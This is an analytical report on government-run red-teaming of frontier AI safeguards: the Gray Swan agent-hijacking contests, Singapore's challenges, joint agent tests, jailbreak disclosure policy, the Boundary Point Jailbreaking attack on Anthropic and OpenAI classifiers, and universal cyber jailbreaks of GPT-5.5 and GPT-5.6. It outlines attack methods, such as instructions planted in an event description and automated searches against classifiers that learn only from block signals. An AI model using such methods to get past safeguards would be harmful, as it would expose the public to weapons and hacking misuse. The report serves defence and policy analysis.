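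But Cunningham and colleagues credit "our additional testing" with finding the old system's weaknesses. They thank UK AISI, CAISI and FAR.AI only in the acknowledgements, for red-teaming various versions. The two accounts are compatible if "our" includes tests that Anthropic arranged with outsiders. Anthropic also had different reasons for writing them, since a post about a partnership naturally gives partners generous credit, while a research paper concentrates on the researchers' own work.

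Some of the weaknesses were not new to Anthropic either. Members of the public who succeeded in the February demonstration, seven months before the September post, had used ciphers, substitutions for harmful words and prompt injection. The institutes may have found new variants of these kinds of attack.

Anthropic continued to run bounties throughout, and said in its February 2026 Risk Report that the programme had averaged more than 100 active hackers a month since May 2025 and paid up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak. The company generally ran a separate bounty before changing the classifiers significantly. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, credits the progress to better classifiers, internal red-teaming, bounties and outside partners such as the two institutes, but does not try to separate their effects.

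The institutes deserve substantial credit for the redesign and an unknown share for the rest, and the public evidence probably can't show more than that. Anthropic could settle much of the question by publishing who first reported each type of flaw. Participants in its bounty must sign a non-disclosure agreement, so outsiders cannot easily compare their findings with the institutes'. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* calls on Anthropic to accept reports of jailbreaks for biological and similar weapons without such an agreement, as it already does for cyber jailbreaks of its later model Claude Fable 5.

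Finding flaws also helps less if repairs are slow. Anthropic acknowledged in the February report that jailbreaks found through its bounty and external red-teaming had taken longer to fix than it had hoped. It had fixed all but the most recent and knew of no universal jailbreak that had become public since May 2025.

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic disclosed in its second Risk Report that its classifiers had not been blocking anything on platforms its contractors used. The gap lasted eleven months, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that a setting meant for internal use had disabled the blocking and the logging, so a contractor needed no jailbreak and left no record for reviewers. When Anthropic searched the old conversations, it flagged 1,197 as high risk, of which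 757 came from its own teams.

None of the institutes' published findings concerned whether the classifiers were switched on everywhere. Cunningham and colleagues had warned in January that infrastructure bugs can act as jailbreaks and that developers need to test the system end to end. In February, Anthropic had estimated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low", and it raised the estimate to "low" after discovering the gap.

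## Public red-teaming challenges and joint tests

In the work with OpenAI and Anthropic, small government teams used privileged access to attack one company's safeguards for months. In spring 2025, UK AISI also helped pay for a contest in which anyone could attack 22 models from eight developers through a website. A contest like this produces far more attacks than a government team could write, but each developer receives a large amount of data instead of a report that explains what to fix.

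### The Gray Swan challenge

Gray Swan, whose platform volunteers later used to attack GPT-5, ran the Agent Red Teaming Challenge from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Gray Swan (2025) named UK AISI as the challenge's main sponsor and judging partner. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers also contributed money, and the prizes totalled $171,800. CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, joined as a co-judge, but Gray Swan (2025) announced this only on 2 April, four days before the challenge ended.

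Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe the design in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. Each of the 44 scenarios gave a model a job, rules and simulated tools, and asked the participant to make it misbehave in a specific way. In one scenario, the model was a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and the participant had to get someone else's records. In another, a calendar assistant read a list of local events, and the participant had to make it delete all of its user's appointments for 2025 by writing only the description of one event. The calendar scenario is an example of agent hijacking, because the participant never talks to the assistant. Gray Swan released the scenarios in four waves and hid the names of the models.

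Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded. The prize money came to less than $3 per success, while Anthropic has offered up to $45,000 for a single universal jailbreak. This comparison makes the contest look cheaper than it was, because many of the attacks were variations on each other, but it was still a cheap way to collect them.

Participants broke every model in every scenario. Five of them tied at 924 different breaks each, and Gray Swan ranked them by speed. There were only 968 combinations of the 22 models and 44 scenarios, so these five had probably broken almost all of them. The success rate per attempt ranged from 1.47 percent against Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning to 6.49 percent against Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. These rates depend on the attackers as well as the models. OpenAI's o3, for example, was added late, after participants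 had practiced for weeks.

Agent hijacking worked much more often than direct attacks did:

| Participant's goal | Direct attacks that worked (%) | Hijacking attacks that worked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Leak confidential information | 7.8 | 29.8 |
| Adopt an objective that conflicts with the rules | 7.0 | no figure |
| Produce prohibited content | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Take a prohibited action | 4.2 | 36.8 |
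| All goals | 5.7 | 27.1 |

Dividing all successes by all attempts gives only 3.4 percent, so Zou and colleagues must have calculated the table's figures differently, perhaps by averaging over scenarios. The hijacking scenarios may also have been easier for attackers. Even so, the nearly fivefold difference is a good reason to worry more about the material an agent reads than about its user's prompts.

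With this many submissions, most of the judging had to be automated. Programs checked whether an agent had made the forbidden tool call, and three language models voted on cases that needed interpretation. A participant who disagreed could appeal to a stronger model and then to a person at UK AISI. The institute's staff handled disputes and helped calibrate the automated judges, but did not review most of the successes. Some of these were doubtful. For example, one participant was credited with a successful attack on an agent forbidden to write French after asking it to repeat the word "week-end" 100 times.

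### Attacks that work on many models

Zou and colleagues applied a stricter automated judge, selected 4,700 of the attacks and ran them against 19 models. The models broke their rules in 20 to 60 percent of scenarios when given one attack per scenario, and most did so in nearly all scenarios when given ten. The attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which were not in the contest.

Attacks that beat the most robust models tended to beat weaker ones too, and models from the same developer often failed in the same way. Participants could reuse one attack just by swapping in a new harmful task. It worked in 58 percent of scenarios on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and in 33 percent on Llama 3.3 70B. Zou had shown in 2023 that attacks could carry over between chatbots, and the contest extended that result to agents. The contest also provided little evidence that better models will be safer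 by default. GPT-4.5 is about ten times the size of GPT-4o, yet attacks on it succeeded slightly more often (2.58 percent against 2.41 percent).

Gray Swan ran a second contest in late 2025, this time only on agent hijacking. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 newer models. An attack usually counted only if it left no trace in the agent's final answer, so that the user would not notice it. Participants succeeded 8,648 times and again hijacked every model at least once. The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

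The second contest measured more precisely how attacks carry over from one model to another. Forty-four attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44 and 81 percent of the time. None of the sampled attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that together succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. These figures may somewhat overstate how well attacks carry over, because participants could refine an attack on several models before submitting it.

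Anthropic proposed the second contest and advised on its design, and its models were the most robust. This is a weak reason for suspicion, since Gray Swan hid the models' names and Anthropic's models had also done best in the first contest. The participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, which is a more important limitation. Gray Swan had also asked developers to switch off any filters around their models, so the results are a poorer guide to finished products than CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent was.

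CAISI helped with the methods of analysis and published its own summary, *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. It pointed out that models differed sharply and that such comparisons can help customers choose a model for an agent, but it did not name the models that did well or badly. The only models CAISI criticised by name were those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it had tested separately. This is consistent with CAISI's duties, though customers who want the ranking have to find the research paper.

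### Who received the attacks

After the first contest, Gray Swan gave the sponsoring developers the full set of attacks, which they could use to build tests for their next models. It did not mention any arrangement for other developers or report what anyone fixed. Most of the attacks exploited a model's tendency to follow the wrong instructions. Developers can't simply correct this tendency as they can the software bugs in ChatGPT Agent.

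Gray Swan's public results in May 2025 left seven of the 22 models anonymous at the developers' request. All seven ranked in the middle or lower half. The paper lists Google DeepMind and Amazon among the developers whose models took part, but none of the 15 named models came from either company, so theirs were probably among the seven. Some of the models were unreleased at the time, which is a better reason for secrecy than a poor score. The researchers planned to publish test cases but keep the leaderboard private, so that developers could not train for the known attacks and criminals could not copy them.

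Gray Swan divided the data differently after the second contest. As Dziemian and colleagues explain, each participating developer received only the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, while UK AISI and CAISI received all the data. The public got 95 attacks on Qwen, all of which had failed on every closed model, and the software for running the scenarios.

This arrangement gives the institutes attack data that no single developer has. Another developer with a fairly robust model would learn a lot from the attacks that beat Opus 4.5, since they would probably beat its model too, but it does not receive them. Either institute could run the attacks against that model and tell the developer the result without handing them over. Gray Swan offers to do something similar on request with its benchmark. CAISI has said only that it will use the data to improve its own measurements and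 the design of future contests.

The hijacking contests have since become routine. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), from the developer Reflection, lists further rounds up to August of that year, again with both institutes. It also describes a three-week public bounty that Reflection and other developers are sponsoring for hijacking attacks on agents as customers use them. This should give a better idea of the risk than attacks on models without their filters.

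### Singapore's challenges

Singapore used public red-teaming to test whether safeguards work in other languages and cultures. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency that regulates and promotes the digital industry, organised its first challenge in late 2024 with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025), 54 experts from nine Asian countries came to Singapore, and 308 people took part online a month later. They looked for cultural stereotypes in four models: Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Meta's Llama 3.1, Cohere's Aya and Singapore's own SEA-LION.

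IMDA told the experts to write as ordinary users would. They could often get a biased answer with a single question, such as which South Korean province had the prettiest people. Trained annotators accepted as biased 1,335 of the 2,209 answers the experts submitted and 1,887 of the 3,104 from the online participants. Both rates are about 60 percent, so even a well-prepared group submitted about two false alarms for every three valid reports.

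IMDA ran the challenge under agreements with the model companies and said that it gave "actionable, targeted feedback". But IMDA listed benchmarks and more testing as next steps, rather than changes to the four models.

The second challenge, in January 2026, was closer to Gray Swan's. IMDA (2026) invited more than 80 experts from 14 countries to extract secrets from seven simulated apps, first in English and then in a language of their own country. It concluded that protections in regional languages were inadequate, but its figures only partly support this. The success rate was higher in the regional languages than in English for two of the four attack categories (53 percent compared with 22, and 59 compared with 48), about the same for the third, and lower for the fourth (26 percent compared with 38). The two underlying models were Google's Gemma 3 and a version of SEA-LION built on Gemma,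 so the pattern may be specific to that model family.

Google and AI Singapore, which develops SEA-LION, supported the challenge. IMDA gave general advice, such as testing the same prompt many times and testing every language separately, but did not say that either developer had changed its model. The success rates overstate how much there was to report, because the organisers had built many of the weaknesses into the apps. One app had almost no safeguards, and another had a serious configuration error for participants to find. IMDA could print successful prompts in full because the secrets were invented.

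### Joint tests of agents

The international network of institutes has run joint tests since November 2024. Nine of its ten members took part in the third test, which was on agents. The United States, which the AI Security Institute lists as the tenth member, did not take part. The European Commission reported that the network published the results to accompany its July 2025 meeting in Vancouver.

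Singapore led the half of the exercise that covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes about 160 tasks, which the institutes translated from English into eight other languages. In some tasks the user asked for something harmful. In others the request was innocent, but a file contained a planted instruction, or the agent had to notice a risk for itself. For example, an agent might have to post a list of tweets, one of which contained a password.

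The institutes tested two models as agents, identified only as Model A and Model B. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* gives a pass rate of about 40 percent in English. In their best languages, Model A reached about 57 percent and Model B about 35 percent. The best result in an earlier test of ordinary conversation was about 99 percent, but that test used different models and topics, so the scores are not directly comparable. An agent could also fail without doing any harm, for example by refusing an innocent task or failing to use its tools, so the low scores reflect harmless failures as well as poor safety.

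Two other models graded the agents' work. People checked the grades and disagreed with one model in about 23 percent of cases and with the other in about 28 percent, usually because the model had been too lenient. In the Gray Swan challenge, the known errors were in the opposite direction, since the automated judges sometimes counted a harmless answer as a break. Both results are reasons to have people check automated grades.

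UK AISI led the other half, which measured how well two open-weight models could solve hacking exercises, rather than whether their safeguards could be bypassed. The institutes varied settings such as how long an agent could keep trying, and found that doubling one limit led to almost no more successes. They also found that bugs in the test environment had affected 13 to 40 percent of the tasks the models failed.

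The institutes said openly that they cared more about comparing methods than about the results. UK AISI's account does not mention a report to any developer. Because Model A is anonymous, its customers can't tell that their agent failed many of these tasks, and its developer may not know either. Anonymity is reasonable in a first attempt at common methods, but keeping all models anonymous would be harder to defend once the methods had settled. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) have since worked together on more realistic tests, with 12 routine tasks such as preparing for a new employee's first day.

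### British advice on inviting reports

People keep finding jailbreaks after contests end. In September 2025, UK AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity authority, published advice for developers that want outsiders to report jailbreaks to them. UK AISI's *From bugs to bypasses* describes the advice as an exploration of how far methods from cybersecurity can help. The advice uses the term "safeguard bypass", which means roughly the same as "jailbreak".

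Professional Security reported that the two bodies had based their principles on the NCSC's research and existing toolkit for software vulnerabilities, and on UK AISI's experience of testing safeguards and judging the Gray Swan challenge. The principles apply to bounty programmes, in which the developer pays for valid reports, and disclosure programmes, in which it accepts reports without promising money. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the two bodies hoped that reports would help developers keep safeguards effective after release, that researchers would get practice, and that responsible disclosure would become more normal.

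According to the advice, a developer needs sound basic security practices before it invites reports, because otherwise it may mishandle them. Sorting and managing the reports can also be expensive.

Suppose a publisher of detective novels asks readers to report any trick that makes its chatbot name the murderer, but assigns nobody to read the reports. A reader sends in a universal jailbreak, hears nothing for three months and posts it online. The publisher has encouraged people to attack its chatbot and gained nothing. It would have done better to decide beforehand who checks reports, who can change the classifier and who replies to the reader.

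Participants in the Gray Swan challenge produced about 2,000 successful attacks a day, and the organisers needed automated judges, two levels of appeal and government staff to deal with them. Few developers will receive that many reports, but most also have less help handling them.

### What AI vendors accept

*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies that sell AI products, taken from lists by the market research firm Gartner. It found no public way to report a vulnerability at 36 percent of them. Another 40 percent paid for reports, 16 percent had a formal programme without payment, and the remaining 8 percent gave only a contact address or something similar. Just 18 percent mentioned AI risks explicitly.

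The overall figures make the companies that the institutes usually test look worse than they are. Only 8 percent of model providers had no reporting channel, compared with 68 percent of data science platforms. About half of the model providers mentioned AI vulnerabilities or products. Many of the other companies build products on someone else's model, as the publisher in the example might. A reader who jailbreaks the publisher's chatbot may not know whether to tell the publisher or the model's developer, and the publisher may have no reporting channel.

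A vendor with a reporting channel may still not accept jailbreaks. Piao and colleagues found that policies on AI vulnerabilities treated model extraction (copying a model through its answers) as in scope 90 percent of the time, prompt injection 71 percent and jailbreaks only 27 percent. Vendors may see prompt injection as a familiar security problem because an outsider attacks the user, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker and the damage is often just an offensive answer. That reasoning makes sense for a shopping assistant but not for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. Vendors therefore most often exclude jailbreak reports, which are the subject of the British advice.

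The study cannot show whether that advice changed anything, since the researchers collected the policies in 2025 at the latest. It also measured what companies promised, and a published policy doesn't prove that anyone acts on reports. Piao and colleagues cite an earlier case in which researchers told several vendors about a flaw in their commercial language models. The researchers received little response and most vendors did not fix the flaw at the time, which is the kind of failure that UK AISI and the NCSC warned about.

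In August 2026, almost a year after the British advice, Rich Barton-Cooper of the research programme MATS and Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, argued in AI Frontiers that researchers still had no safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks to AI companies. There are exceptions, such as Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks, and some people have proposed an independent clearinghouse. Nearly all model providers in the 2025 study had some channel for reports, so the main obstacle at the large developers is probably their terms for accepting them, such as which flaws count and whether the finder must keep quiet.

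## What UK AISI publishes about the jailbreaks it finds

Leading developers invite UK AISI to attack their models, so it has little of the trouble that outside researchers have in reporting jailbreaks. It is harder for the institute to decide how much to tell everyone else. In February 2026 it published a research paper on an attack that had beaten classifiers at both Anthropic and OpenAI. That spring it broke the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and OpenAI released the model without the institute confirming that the fix worked.

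### The stated policy

UK AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, set out a short publication policy in February 2024 (AI Safety Institute, 2024). It would keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent anyone from using them to manipulate the results. It aimed to publish "a select portion" of those results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national security information.

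Almost any jailbreak could fall under these exceptions. A working jailbreak is sensitive by nature, the safeguard it defeats usually belongs to a company, and a jailbreak for weapons or hacking also concerns national security. The policy does not specify who decides whether something is proprietary. Many software researchers set a deadline after which they will publish a flaw that the developer has not fixed, but the policy sets no such deadline for the institute.

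The institute also warned that its evaluations were not comprehensive, that it did not aim to declare any system "safe", and that it was not responsible for developers' release decisions. The lack of published findings about a model is therefore not a sign that it passed.

Later statements leave the institute just as much discretion over what it publishes. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* says that the sensitivity of its work prevents it from publishing the full scope of its methods and objectives. The agenda lists three ways for the research to have an effect: informing policymakers and national security partners, shaping international standards, and passing problems such as safeguard vulnerabilities to developers. When UK AISI described its work with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025, it said the purposes were to help governments understand the risks of AI and to help developers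 improve their security. It can do both without telling the public anything, so it largely decides case by case whether to publish.

### Boundary Point Jailbreaking

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks. All six authors work at UK AISI. Their program sends a system a very large number of requests and gradually improves its attack based only on whether the system blocked each one.

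An ordinary customer can see that too, so the attack doesn't need the classifier scores that Anthropic gave the institutes in 2025. UK AISI still had one advantage over ordinary customers, because the companies would not ban the accounts it used for the attack.

In November 2025 the team attacked the classifiers that guarded Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 against biological misuse, and the classifier that reads users' requests to GPT-5. It then tested the resulting jailbreaks on questions the program had not been given. The scores measure how much of a checklist of technical details the answers contained.

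| | Anthropic's classifiers | GPT-5's input classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Requests needed to develop the attack | 660,000 | 800,000 |
| Cost of those requests | $330 | $210 |
| Average score without the attack | 0% | 0% |
| Average score with the attack | 25.5% | 75.6% |
| Best score in 50 tries per question, on average | 39.9% | 94.3% |

With simple follow-up prompting, Claude's average score rose to 68 percent. These averages leave out attempts that returned nothing, so they overstate what an attacker would get from a single try. The team considered getting past each model's own refusals the easy part, and relied on an existing jailbreak that a person had found.

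The low cost is also somewhat misleading, because the team spent months developing the method. Anthropic had designed its classifiers to stop people with less skill, time and money. Even so, the company confirmed that this was the first fully automated attack it knew of to beat them under these conditions, and that the result would have counted as a universal jailbreak in its bounty programme. OpenAI confirmed that it knew of no earlier automated attack that had beaten GPT-5's input classifier without starting from a human's jailbreak.

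### What the companies and the public were given

UK AISI told both companies about the attack at least six weeks before publication, and both reproduced it with the institute's help. According to Davies and colleagues, the companies were still working on mitigations when the paper appeared. The AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a shorter post for a wider audience, says that both had developed measures against this particular attack and that the institute was helping to test them. The post gives no figures for how well the measures worked.

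Six weeks is less than half the 90 days that software researchers often allow, and the repairs were unfinished. The team defends the timing by arguing that no one can simply patch this flaw, because the attack exploits basic properties of classifiers. If a developer trains its classifier to block one of the resulting jailbreaks, the attacker can run the program again. If the team is right, a few more weeks of secrecy would have helped less than they would for an ordinary bug.

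The team withheld its code, the jailbreaks it used against the two companies' systems, some techniques that made the attack faster and more stable, and some of its methods for getting fuller answers. It published one example of a successful attack, against a simple classifier it had built for practice.

UK AISI also checked whether it had withheld enough by watching experienced research engineers try to build the attack from the public paper. It concluded that the engineers would need substantial further research to succeed against a real system. A researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack, even with the institute's help. The test with engineers is better evidence than a tester's own opinion that a description is harmless, though the institute did not report how many engineers took part or how far they got.

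The protection will weaken as AI models become better programmers. The AI Security Institute estimated in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that the length of cyber tasks models can complete without help doubles roughly every eight months. Work that took a specialist several weeks in early 2026 may take far less time for a specialist with a good coding agent.

### The recommended defence

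Davies and colleagues recommend "batch-level monitoring", which means looking for suspicious patterns across many requests instead of judging each one alone. In the detective-novel chatbot example, the classifier might wrongly pass one strange question about the murderer, but the publisher should still notice a reader who asks 660,000 such questions.

Account bans are a simple form of this defence, and the team acknowledges that bans would probably have stopped its own accounts. If the system blocked a third of the 660,000 requests and the company banned each account after 100 blocks, the attacker would need 2,200 accounts. That would discourage most amateurs, but a criminal group might buy accounts in bulk, so the company would also have to recognise when many accounts are part of the same attack.

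This kind of monitoring mostly catches people searching for a jailbreak and, like account bans, does little against people who copy a finished one. The team therefore recommends several layers of defence, some that act immediately and others that review traffic afterwards, so that the system as a whole stays secure even when individual requests get through. It also found that better single-request defences could make the attack slower and more complicated, though they were unlikely to prevent it.

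### Why the team published

The team gave three reasons for publishing. First, nobody can patch the weakness, so people who rely on classifiers for other purposes should know about it too. Second, the basic idea is natural enough that sophisticated attackers are probably exploring something similar. Third, the result points to a better defence, and the team thought the value of telling defenders outweighed the small additional risk of informing attackers.

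The second reason is the weakest. It may well be true, but the team offered no evidence that attackers were working on the idea, and people could say the same about almost any attack they wanted to publish. The third is more persuasive because it depends on something a developer can act on. If the only lesson had been that classifiers fail, publication would have been much harder to justify.

### GPT-5.5

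The second case concerns a flaw in one product, GPT-5.5. OpenAI treated the model as a step up in hacking ability from its earlier models and added protections against using it to search for software vulnerabilities on a large scale or to combine several into one attack. OpenAI used the same layers of defence as in its biological safeguards and gave verified security professionals fuller access.

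Cyber safeguards are difficult to design because defenders and attackers often ask for the same thing. A company's security team needs to know whether a flaw in its website is exploitable, and an attacker needs to know the same about someone else's website. A monitor that blocks every such question would make the model useless to the security team.

OpenAI wrote in the system card for GPT-5.5 that UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert work. The jailbreak got the model to produce prohibited material for every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acted as an agent. As in 2025, the test covered only harms that OpenAI had thought of.

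OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards. UK AISI could not verify that the final version worked, because the version OpenAI gave it had "a configuration issue". OpenAI did not explain the issue or why it could not supply a corrected version before the release. It said it remained committed to working with the institute.

OpenAI also had evidence from outside red-teamers who had attacked the cyber safeguards. The final version blocked all the serious jailbreaks that OpenAI had verified from those campaigns, but OpenAI reported no equivalent result for UK AISI's jailbreak. Even if the final version did block it, a variant might have worked, and the testers who received the faulty version were best placed to find one.

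UK AISI separately published an evaluation of GPT-5.5's cyber capabilities. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes a widely read AI blog, noted on 30 April that the institute had found GPT-5.5 comparable to Anthropic's Claude Mythos at finding security vulnerabilities. He added that GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos, was generally available. The public therefore depended on GPT-5.5's safeguards to stop attackers from using this ability, which makes the missing retest more serious.

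### GPT-5.6

UK AISI continued to find jailbreaks in OpenAI's next family of models, which includes the flagship GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026), the institute and the company went through several rounds of attack and repair, and the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them, apparently without weakening its hacking ability.

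OpenAI had put far more effort into testing these safeguards than any before them. Its automated search for universal jailbreaks used more than 700,000 hours of computing on graphics chips. The best attack from that search at first succeeded on 10 percent of a set of cyber tasks, and on none after OpenAI improved the defences. With the safeguards' blocking switched off, the same attack succeeded on 83 percent, so it had failed because of the defences and not because it impaired the model.

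UK AISI's testers could read the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, and they saw immediately how the classifiers labelled each attempt. This access may explain their success, although four private red-teaming organisations could also see the reasoning and the labels. OpenAI wrote that it had mitigated everything those four organisations found before launch. It wrote only that it "has worked to reproduce and mitigate" the specific jailbreaks UK AISI found, and that the institute expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

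Each repeated round served as a retest and showed that the previous repairs had not been enough. OpenAI did not report that UK AISI had tested the last repairs before release, though it promised more testing of the model.

The monitor's results also suggest that it was weaker on cyber misuse. In a deliberately difficult test, OpenAI's monitor flagged 94.8 percent of the dangerous biological examples but only 80.6 percent of the cyber ones. The two sets may have differed in difficulty, but the gap fits the institute's experience.

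OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the institute's pessimistic forecast. It had reported the institute's praise in September 2025, and readers could reasonably wonder whether it would ever publish the less flattering opinions.

### Whether jailbreaking is getting harder

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* is the institute's most systematic attempt to put such findings in context. The *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (AI Security Institute, 2025) describes it as the institute's first public overview, based on two years of testing. By then, the institute had studied more than 30 advanced systems and found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it tested. The jailbroken models' answers were nearly as accurate as those of similar models without safeguards.

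The best evidence of progress is the institute's comparison of two unnamed systems, which differed roughly 40-fold in how long they took to break. OpenAI's two system cards allow a rough extension into 2026:

| System | Type of misuse | Expert time to find a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| First unnamed system | Biological | About 10 minutes |
| Second unnamed system, six months later | Biological | More than 7 hours |
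| GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | Cyber | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Cyber | Often within hours |

The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said that "huge strides are being made". This is probably true for the best-defended systems, but two searches are weak evidence for it because finding a jailbreak is partly luck. If the time it takes varies like the wait for a random event, two equally strong systems would still differ by a factor of 40 or more in about one comparison out of twenty. The difference is more likely to be real than that calculation alone suggests, because an attack that was already public broke the first system, while the second required a new one.

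The AI Security Institute gave a more cautious account than the press release. It found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems and that safeguards were often much weaker outside biology. Some models answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak. Open-weight models had improved less, since anyone who downloads one can cheaply remove its refusal training and switch off any monitor around it.

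More capable models were not reliably better protected. The institute compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks from the Gray Swan challenge and found an R² of 0.097, so capability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in robustness. It concluded that safeguards depend mainly on how much effort a company puts into them. That makes results for individual companies more useful to publish, but the institute did not name the systems it compared, so customers can't tell which companies have made the effort.

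The figures for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 suggest that serious protection has begun to spread beyond biology. GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards held for six hours, whereas the model Davies described in his talk lasted only about ten minutes outside biology. The July result is weak evidence of a decline, because the testers had so much inside information about GPT-5.6.

Automated attacks will also make hours of expert work a less useful measure. Boundary Point Jailbreaking took months to develop, but anyone with the program can run it unattended. A system might therefore become easier to break with the right software even if human experts need longer to break it each year.

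### Whether UK AISI should publish

One argument for publishing is that companies outside the private exchange with Anthropic and OpenAI also use classifiers, and they cannot prepare for an attack they have never heard of. Publication also lets other researchers check the institute's claims and gives customers and legislators a more accurate idea of how reliable safeguards are.

But attackers read the same papers. The ten-minute result shows how much a published attack can help them, since the institute's expert only had to find a known technique and apply it. Developers also fix their models at different speeds, so an attack may still work on the slower developers' models long after the first company to hear of it has fixed its own.

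Much of the disagreement goes away if one separates disclosing that a jailbreak exists from disclosing how it works. AI Frontiers published a proposal under which policymakers, users and the wider public would learn that a jailbreak exists once it is safe to tell them. The GPT-5.5 case supports this. Customers benefited from learning that an expert had got past the safeguards on every test request in six hours and that UK AISI had been unable to confirm the fix. Attackers learned that a jailbreak was possible, which they would probably have assumed anyway, but almost nothing about how to find it.

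Boundary Point Jailbreaking also supports publishing a method, but under narrower conditions. The affected companies had been warned and could reproduce the attack, the published account left out details that would have made it easier to copy, and defenders could do something useful about it even without a complete fix. A specific jailbreak that a developer could repair in a few days would meet few of these conditions, and publishing it early would mainly help attackers.

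Outsiders can only partly check the claims. They can examine the reasoning and try the general approach on a simple classifier, but they can't easily repeat the main experiments without the withheld details. Anthropic and OpenAI could confirm the results because they had the institute's help and their own systems to test. Their confirmation is good evidence in this case, because neither company had an obvious reason to exaggerate the success of an attack on its own product.

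The institute's treatment of other developers is harder to defend. The only companies it mentioned notifying in advance were those whose systems it had tested. If it told no one else, other developers with similar classifiers learned of the attack on the same day as potential attackers. The clearinghouse that AI Frontiers proposes would tell all affected parties about a vulnerability before it became public. For an attack this general, UK AISI could do something similar by sending other developers a confidential warning at the start of the six weeks.

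For flaws in particular products, the institute could publish a few facts about each model it tests: how long testers took to find the first universal jailbreak, what access they had, and whether they had retested the version that customers would use. OpenAI disclosed most of this for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. None of it would help anyone carry out an attack. If the institute published it routinely, the public would not have to rely on each developer to volunteer it.

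## Testing that relies on classified knowledge

UK AISI keeps the details of its jailbreaks from the public but can tell the developer how they work. Testers who rely on state secrets often can't share such details even with the developer. In the United States, government nuclear experts helped Anthropic build a classifier without telling the company the secrets the classifier was meant to protect. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a classified test of models' hacking abilities and gave the National Security Agency (NSA) the final decision on which models the test covers.

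### Why some tests need secrets

Before testers can conclude that a safeguard failed, someone has to judge whether the model's answer was dangerous. OpenAI could hire biologists to attack GPT-5 because much of the relevant science is in journals that anyone can read. Few people outside government know enough about nuclear weapons to do the same. A physicist without access to classified information might worry about a long, confident answer that would never lead to a working weapon, or overlook a dull remark that solves one of the hardest problems.

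Testing for cyberattacks relies only partly on classified knowledge, since testers can often run an attack and see whether it works. But they also need to know whether the model adds anything to what hostile states can already do, and intelligence agencies know far more about that than companies do.

Suppose a publisher of detective novels has a chatbot with access to every chapter of a forthcoming book except the last, which only the editor has read. The chatbot tells a reader that the gardener did it. The programmers can't tell whether it has worked out the ending or guessed wrong. The editor can, but if she tells them that this answer must never appear again, she reveals who the murderer is. She could instead give them a list of topics to watch for, such as greenhouses and weedkiller, but a clever programmer would learn something from that too.

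### The nuclear classifier

Anthropic's partnership with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that looks after America's nuclear weapons, began in April 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that its wider purpose was to find safe ways to use Claude in top secret environments. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that the two had developed a classifier to separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy.

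The knowledge passed from the government to the company in five steps:

1. NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude models in a secure environment.
2. Drawing on that work, NNSA wrote a list of nuclear risk indicators, at a level of classification that allowed Anthropic's team to see it.
3. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
4. Anthropic used example prompts from NNSA to generate hundreds of test prompts, some worrying and some harmless, and ran them through the classifier.
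5. NNSA checked the classifier's labels, and Anthropic refined the system and repeated the cycle.

NNSA never had to explain why an indicator was dangerous. It also never had to see what Anthropic's customers had written, because all the test prompts were artificial. There were more than 300 of them, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic called the gap between a security agency and a private company the hardest part of the project.

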